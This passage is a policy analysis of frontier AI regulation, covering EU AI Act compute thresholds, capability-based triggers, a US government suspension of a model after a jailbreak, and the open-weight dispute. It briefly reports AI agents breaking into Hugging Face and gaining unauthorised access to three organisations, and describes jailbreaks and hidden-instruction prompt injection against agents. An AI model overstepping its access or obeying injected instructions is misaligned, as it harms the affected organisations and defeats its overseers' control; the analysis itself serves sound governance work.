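A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. For providers that sign it, the Commission will mostly check whether they follow it. Providers that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026).

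The open-source exemption rests on the idea that publishing a model already makes it transparent. It therefore waives only the duties to provide documentation and appoint an EU representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can't ban commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Developers may forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. They can sell optional support, but they lose the exemption if the model is available only on their own website and visitors have to pay or look at advertisements.

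C loses all three exemptions when its model counts as a systemic-risk model. Of the duties that then apply, appointing a representative may be the most useful to the Commission, because C might otherwise have nobody in the EU to answer the Commission's questions.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model did.

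D spent 10^22 FLOP on a model that originally took 4×10^25. A third of the original compute would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,300 times what D used. If D didn't know C's figure and couldn't estimate it, the Commission would instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and D used only 0.3% of that. D is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model, although the Act's separate rules for finished AI products may apply to its app.

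The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It also reasons that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. But D needed very little compute to specialise C's model in hacking, and removing a model's safeguards can take just as little. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, might argue that D has significantly changed the systemic risk and that the one-third figure is only indicative. D could cite the Commission's *General FAQ* in reply, which says developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third.

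The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Anyone whose modification of an ordinary model meets it has duties only for that modification. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets it becomes the provider of another systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

D could still become responsible for the whole of C's model in another way. Suppose C supplies the model outside the EU under terms that clearly exclude any use in the EU. If D builds the model into its app and sells the app in the EU anyway, D counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. D, a two-person startup, would then have every duty that comes with a 4×10^25 FLOP model, however little fine-tuning it did.

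### Models used in-house and narrow models

A is the only easy case, because it sells access to a model at fifty times the threshold and has little chance of showing that the model is behind the frontier.

B's model is at twenty times the threshold, but B may never place it on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. If B managed clients' money with its model, or used it to screen job applicants in the EU, the model would probably be covered. If the model only writes B's code and trades with B's own money, B can argue that neither condition applies.

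Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. That helps with models being prepared for customers, but much less with models that developers never intend to release.

E's biology model probably falls outside these rules. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. E used exactly 10^23, and its model designs molecules. The European Commission also lists models that only forecast weather or play chess as out of scope, even at ten times E's compute. Finally, supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, and a university could argue that its activity isn't commercial.

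E's model might still count as general-purpose, because a model that misses these criteria qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats some biology models as general-purpose on this basis. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, so the legislators evidently had such models in mind. But Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so if E's model is too narrow to qualify, the Commission can't designate it, however dangerous it is.

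### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It has sole authority over general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted, and acts through the AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

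Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For A, 3% would be $600 million. For C, it would be $6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A provider can also be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web.

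Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, came out in July 2025. If xAI offered it in the EU that month, the company still has months to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, which fits the earlier date better.

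Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, and stressed that a request doesn't imply a finding of wrongdoing.

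The safety requests followed the summer's breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. But the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

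Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to the same Euronews report. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so it raises much the same difficulty as B. If the Commission pursues the matter, it may have to decide how much of a developer's internal work the Act covers.

As of these reports, the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or finding of infringement. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

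Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no listed or designated model, and neither do its FAQ and guidelines. One website claims that the Commission has designated three models, but this is unverified.

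A model acquires systemic-risk status automatically by meeting the legal test, so models can have the status even though there is no public list of them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office therefore already treats some models as systemic-risk models, but without a list, outsiders can't check whether a particular developer has notified the Office.

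### Whether to raise the 10^25 line

The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that tens of models were about to cross it. The Commission had not committed to a change. It accepts in its FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires, and it could do so by delegated act. Bertuzzi describes the difficulty as keeping up with the market without making the law unpredictable.

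The case for raising the compute threshold is that it no longer fits the legal test. The test follows the most advanced models, while the threshold has stayed fixed and is now a fiftieth of the largest known training run. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold, so the law presumes that this 2024 model still matches the best models of 2026. Its provider can contest the presumption, but if dozens of providers do the same, the AI Office will spend much of its time on models that hardly anyone regards as frontier models.

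A similar argument has begun in the United States. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He estimated the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP and warned that the cutoff would burden smaller developers. His objection applies less to Anthropic's draft, which covers only developers that also have high revenue or research spending. It applies more to the EU's rule, which gives a startup that crosses 10^25 FLOP the same duties as Google.

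Raising the threshold to 10^26 would keep A's model in the class and remove the presumption for C's. Under the present threshold, C has to notify the Commission before training and assess the risks before it publishes the weights. Under the higher one, the Commission could still designate C's model individually, but it would probably learn what the model could do only after release, and C's duties would start once copies were already in circulation.

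Keeping the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP doesn't solve the problem of efficient models such as Kimi K2.5, which already fall below it. The Commission could instead raise the threshold and add a benchmark score as a second indicator of high-impact capabilities. The criteria would then be closer to the legal test and would cover some capable models that took little compute to train. But developers would know their score only after training, and someone would have to choose the benchmark and prevent developers from deliberately scoring below the cutoff.

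## Rules triggered by a tested dangerous capability

A benchmark score, which the European Commission could add, would still rank a model against its rivals. A capability trigger applies only when a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as taking over a company's network without human help, so much depends on how the law describes that ability and how evaluators test for it.

### What the trigger has to specify

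"Can help with cyberattacks" won't work as a legal test, because a search engine can do that too. Lawmakers have to settle eight points before a developer can tell whether its model is covered. The right-hand column gives invented wording for a cyber trigger.

| Element | What lawmakers have to decide | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | Which act counts | Taking over a simulated company network in an attack of about 32 steps |
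| Level of skill | Whom the model would be helping | A user who has never broken into a network and only types in the goal |
| Comparison | Which existing tools to measure against | Tools available to the public on 1 January 2025 could not do it |
| Test | What result counts as a pass | At least one complete attack in ten attempts |
| Tester | Who runs it | A licensed laboratory that the developer does not choose |
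| Effort | How hard the tester tries to draw out the ability | Safeguards off, with the software and computing budget of a serious criminal group |
| Date | When the test takes place | Before first internal use or release, and every six months afterwards |
| Consequence | What a pass leads to | A report to the regulator, protection of the weights against theft, and further tests |

Whether a model triggers a rule can depend on what testers compare it with. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level in biology. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a gradual increase from going unnoticed. Suppose ten successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by one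 percentage point over the previous model. If testers compared each model only with its predecessor, none would cross a five-point threshold, even though the tenth would be ten points above the starting level.

A fixed date has the opposite fault, because almost every model will eventually pass the test, including many that add nothing to what criminals can already download. Rules meant to stop a capability from spreading are then pointless, though a duty to watch for customers who misuse it may still be useful.

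Testing effort matters because a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with software tools, more time and several tries. If testers put in less effort than attackers would, they will pass dangerous models as safe. The sample also repeats the test every six months, because attackers keep finding new methods after a release.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once per billion flight hours. For each nuclear plant, the British regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below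 one in a million.

An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold, because it starts from the harm that society wants to avoid. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model could lead to harm, and then find the capability at which the risk would become too high.

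Suppose a government will accept one extra successful attack per century and estimates that 20 novices a year would attempt one. That allows 0.01 extra attacks a year, so a model may raise each novice's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.01 ÷ 20). If 200 people a year would try, the limit is ten times stricter. A capability threshold based on this calculation depends on the same guesses, but once it is in force, a tester only has to check what the model can do.

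Some American proposals would nevertheless put a risk threshold into law. Anthropic has turned its June framework into a draft bill under which the government could block a large developer's model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The summary gives a figure for the severity of the harm but none for its likelihood. A judge may be able to apply this threshold in an emergency, but it would be a poor way to decide which models need testing.

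### What a simulated attack can prove

AISI's 32-step network attack, described earlier, is a good candidate for a cyber trigger. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. Even one complete run shows that a model can carry out a long attack on an undefended network, which is enough to justify the consequences in the sample trigger.

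Passing the test is not enough to show that the model could shut down a real hospital with a defended network. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber refers partly to automated operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which is a harder task than the one tested. A failed test is even weaker evidence of what the model can do, since the tester may have used the model badly.

Ten attempts are also too few to support a precise threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% after 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% after 6 in 10, so the improvement between April and May could be due to chance. If a law set the threshold at 5 successes in 10, a model with a true rate of 50% would fall below it 38% of the time.

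A threshold of a 50% success rate would make little sense, because an attacker whose model succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, provided the failures don't alert the target. For the same reason, the sample trigger requires only one complete run. It would have a 97% chance of detecting a model with a 30% success rate, but only a 40% chance of detecting one with a 5% rate.

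### What a trial with novices can prove

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which some of 153 novices had access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest worked without AI. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five people).

The result counts against a legal presumption that any model with strong biology knowledge makes a novice dangerous, but it doesn't establish that the models were safe. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the success rate runs from nine percentage points lower to six points higher, so the models might have almost doubled the rate without the trial showing it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting the 0.05-point change in the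 earlier illustration would take millions of participants.

A trial of this kind also takes months, and by then developers have released newer models. It measures how much a model helps beginners, so it can't rule out that the model would help a trained virologist.

Because proof is hard to get in biology, lawmakers have to choose what happens when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent. Each company had not shown that its new model had reached the company's biology threshold, but acted because it could not rule that out. A law could use the same standard, but it would then cover some models only because their tests were inconclusive.

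### Testing a few models or a thousand

The number of false alarms depends on both the test's accuracy and how many of the tested models are dangerous. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Measuring them would require knowing for certain which models are dangerous.

| Average result | 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous | 15 frontier models, 5 of them dangerous |
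|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found | 9 | 4.5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless models flagged | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 15% | 90% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but in the first it wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless models, more than five times the nine dangerous models it correctly identifies.

A second test of the flagged models would help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, about eight dangerous models and two or three harmless ones would remain flagged. But two tests with the same weakness would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should be a different kind of test. When a law covers many models, the consequence of a first positive result should also be mild, because a developer can tolerate another test after a false alarm but not the withdrawal of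 its product.

These figures support using a cheap filter to choose which models get the full test, although a filter based on compute would again miss small models with dangerous capabilities.

### The incentive not to look

If a developer's duties begin when it has evidence of a dangerous capability, it can avoid those duties by not collecting the evidence. If testing is required, the developer can run the test with weak tools and little time, then truthfully report that the model did not show the capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar concern that risk thresholds might encourage developers to produce artificially low risk estimates.

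The usual reply is to make testing compulsory and have someone other than the developer do it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

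The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means an understaffed agency would let untested models through. Private evaluators could do some of the testing. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours. Gottheimer thinks outside organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

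Lawmakers could also presume that an untested model has the capability, much as the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities. A developer would then want a test, because only a test could release it from the duties. But it would want an easy test, so the law would have to specify who runs the test and how much effort it must involve. Applying the presumption to every model would burden thousands of harmless projects, so this approach needs a filter too.

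Government testers may also face pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A company whose model fails a test and a competitor whose model passes both need to trust that the results had technical reasons.

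### The American order of June 2026

The United States already has a capability trigger, although compliance is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition refers to neither compute nor money, and the benchmark doesn't cover biology.

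A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval.

The administration finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither side has to release the results or disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive.

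Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but keeping the whole framework secret is harder to defend. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review.

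Semafor's *View* is less critical of the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government early knowledge of what is coming. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If that is right, the order works much like a frontier rule, even though its definition depends on capability alone.

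### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a different tool, export controls, to restrict a model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government directed the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

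The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

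Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government has not published its side. If the account is accurate, the decision failed to meet the third element of a trigger, because nobody had compared the result with what existing tools could do.

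Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much capability they add to existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks they work for
- how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain them

The criteria would have helped in June, when the jailbreak apparently added little. Over several years, though, the first criterion has a weakness, because its baseline shifts as each new model makes the next look less remarkable.

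The consequence also seems to have been far heavier than the evidence justified. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and said that applying this standard generally would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The draft bill it later circulated would have required the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model. That might take longer, and if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, suspending the model three days after release would have seemed reasonable.

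The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. Altman didn't object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

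Lutnick's wording is hard to reconcile with an order that does not authorise advance approval, and it supports Ball's complaint that voluntary testing had become licensing in practice. The episode shows how government can judge models one by one without a legal trigger. Officials could act within days, but developers could not know beforehand which result would lead to a suspension.

### The five cases under a capability trigger

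The table compares the June order with the sample cyber trigger, assuming that the sample is law and that outside testing is compulsory.

| Case | June 2026 order | Sample cyber trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A, large API seller | Can volunteer; covered if the NSA judges its model capable enough | Probably covered |
| B, internal-only lab | Little practical effect, because B plans no release | Covered if its model completes the attack |
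| C, foreign open-weight firm | Reportedly outside the vetting | Probably not covered yet |
| D, two-person startup | Reportedly outside the vetting | Covered if its fine-tuned model completes the attack |
| E, university biology group | Not covered, because the benchmark is for cyber | Not covered |

A's model is as large as any known and would probably finish the simulated attack at least once. A would object that the sample tests the model with safeguards off, while its customers use it with safeguards on. Both tests are useful, because testing without safeguards shows what a thief who stole the weights could do, and testing with them shows what a customer could do.

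B would be covered because the sample requires a test before internal use. But B has no product that would alert the regulator to the model's existence. To enforce a capability trigger against a lab like this, the regulator would need registration or reporting rules, and those rules need some other trigger, such as compute or spending.

C's model would probably fail to finish the test, because its cyber skills are last year's and predate the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If C stays a year behind, its models will reach that level around April 2027, and the trigger will then cover them without a change in the law. Once the weights are public, anyone can test C's model without C's help, but by then a test can no longer prevent their release.

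D's case shows most clearly how this rule differs from every rule based on money or compute. Its 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning wouldn't bring it under those rules, but this one depends only on whether the finished product can carry out the attack. D might reply that C's free model can do nearly as much. That wouldn't help under the sample's fixed comparison date, but it might under a moving one. D would also have trouble predicting the test result, since a little extra training could move a model from failing to passing.

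E needs a separate biology trigger, and one based on help to novices would probably not cover its model. A tool that designs molecules is most useful to people who already know how to make and handle them, so the law would have to refer to help for experts. Testing would also be difficult. An evaluator could have the model design a more dangerous toxin, but would have to make the toxin to confirm that the design worked. Using harmless substitutes would avoid that danger but leave some doubt about whether the result applies to real toxins.

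## Models whose weights are published

The developer of a closed model can still act if someone finds a danger after release. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, which it took offline in June and brought back with a new filter. If Anthropic had published the weights, the shutdown would have affected only its own servers, and anyone with a copy could have kept running the model without the filter.

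A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or make them switch to a safer version. Other people can also share copies with the safeguards removed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks.

Many users want open weights because no developer or government can switch off a copy that a company runs itself. After the June directive, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as their foreign customers, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. By mid-2026, Chinese models were processing about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

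### Where a duty can still apply

A law can impose duties at five points in the life of an open-weight model.

| Point | Who has the duty | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer | Tests, and a delay or refusal if the results are bad | Needs a government with power over the developer |
| At release | Developer | Documentation, licence terms, early access for defenders | Criminals ignore licences |
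| On modification | Whoever alters the model | New tests when someone adds a dangerous skill | Regulators can't see private changes |
| On hosting | Download sites and cloud providers | Fewer easy places to get or run the model | Existing copies remain |
| On use | Users and deployers | Penalties for attacks, safety duties for businesses | Often comes after the harm |

Only a duty that applies before release can keep a dangerous model from spreading at all. Testing an open-weight model is useful even if the people who misuse it will first remove its safeguards, because evaluators can test it with the safeguards removed. The result shows what an attacker would have, which the developer needs to know before deciding whether to publish. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers the common objection that removable safeguards make testing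 pointless by arguing that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is weaker and only partly convincing, because a closed developer that offers fine-tuning can watch for abuse and stop it.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, it could still watch how people used the model and decide not to publish the weights. A law could require a longer interval and give defenders access during it.

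After publication, duties are easiest to enforce on people who operate openly. The startup in case D sells an app under its own name, so a regulator can order it to test the app. An anonymous person who makes the same changes to C's model and passes copies to friends is much harder to find.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Developers would have an easier decision if they could build safeguards that fine-tuning doesn't undo. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This filtering did not harm the models' unrelated skills, and up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training largely failed to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it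 in a prompt.

This is encouraging, though the test was small. The further training took about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. D used about 800 times as much. The gap would be narrower for a larger model like C's, which needs more computation per token, but the experiment still doesn't show that the safeguard would hold against a well-equipped startup.

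The approach also suits some dangers better than others. The university group in case E can't remove the biology from a biology model. Hacking draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a developer who removed one would probably damage the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned modular training, which his company and AE Studio have researched, as another possibly promising method. For now, a regulator has little reason to assume that an open-weight model's safeguards will last.

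### What a release adds

People who defend open weights often propose a marginal-risk test, which measures how much a release adds to what people can already do. The baseline includes search engines, textbooks, closed models and existing open-weight models.

The test shaped an early American position. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risks and be ready to act if they grew.

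Suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 2% chance of success using existing tools. If a newly published model raises the chance to 10%, it adds 1.6 successful attacks a year. A second model that raises it to 10.5% adds only 0.1. Each comparable model makes the next release look safer, even though the total danger has grown slightly. A law that judged each release only by the danger it adds might stop the first developer and let all the others publish, so every developer would have a reason to wait for someone else to go first.

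The test must also account for what would have happened without the release. If another firm would have published a similar model four months later anyway, the first release adds about 0.5 attacks in total (1.6 × 4/12). The main harm is that defenders lose four months of preparation. That loss may be serious if they are repairing hospital networks, or trivial if they had no plans to do anything.

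*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese open-weight models available by September 2026. An American developer who published a model no better at hacking than these would add little risk. C would probably pass the test too, because its model's cyber skills are a year behind the frontier and the best open-weight models are less than a year behind. The first open-weight model to match the cyber skills of Mythos Preview would add more risk.

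People can still disagree about how to compare open and closed models. Treating an equally capable closed model as fully equivalent makes releasing open weights look safer than it is, because a closed model's developer can watch for attackers and cut off their access.

### The dispute of July 2026

Before Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

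The argument quickly became more heated after K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack and partly to protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Other reported options included sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distilling American models and, according to Lawfare, legal liability for companies that host Chinese models.

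Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that a ban is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions on open models.

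Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He instead wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt. He also thought that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

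Critics including David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many of the closed developers' safety views are sincere but that cheaper open models threaten those developers' position.

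Amodei's measures would help his company in some ways, since chip controls slow its Chinese rivals and a crackdown on distillation protects its product. The other side has interests too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, which builds services on other companies' models, benefits from cheaper ones. Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, so their motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

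Dean Ball added an economic argument, calling open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. In reply, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* defends a mix of open and proprietary models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

### Do open weights favour defenders?

This part of the dispute is factual, and the answer probably depends on the kind of attack. The signatories' case is strongest in cybersecurity, where many teams can use a model to search for flaws at once and fix them before anyone exploits them. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and a small hospital may take months to do so.

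Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Giving everyone the same model would not remove that difference in speed. He presents this as a concern to investigate through testing. The signatories give no biological example, so both sides may be right about the danger each has in mind.

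Defenders who use open models also have to protect the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over an AI agent within 15 attacks. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These were the lowest and highest rates, and they partly reflect how well each developer trains its models. But open-weight models generally did worse, so a hospital that runs one as a security agent may create a new weakness.

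A closed developer can give defenders early access to its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so defenders don't always need published weights. But someone then chooses which defenders get access, and in June the American government cut off all foreign defenders.

### Who may refuse a release?

People who agree about the facts could still disagree about who should decide whether a model's weights are published. The signatories would leave the decision mostly with developers until someone demonstrates a harm. But published weights can't be recalled if a harm appears later. Amodei would require tests before publication, but he does not specify in his reply to the letter who could block a model that did badly. The bill that Anthropic later drafted would give that decision to a federal judge, but only for large developers.

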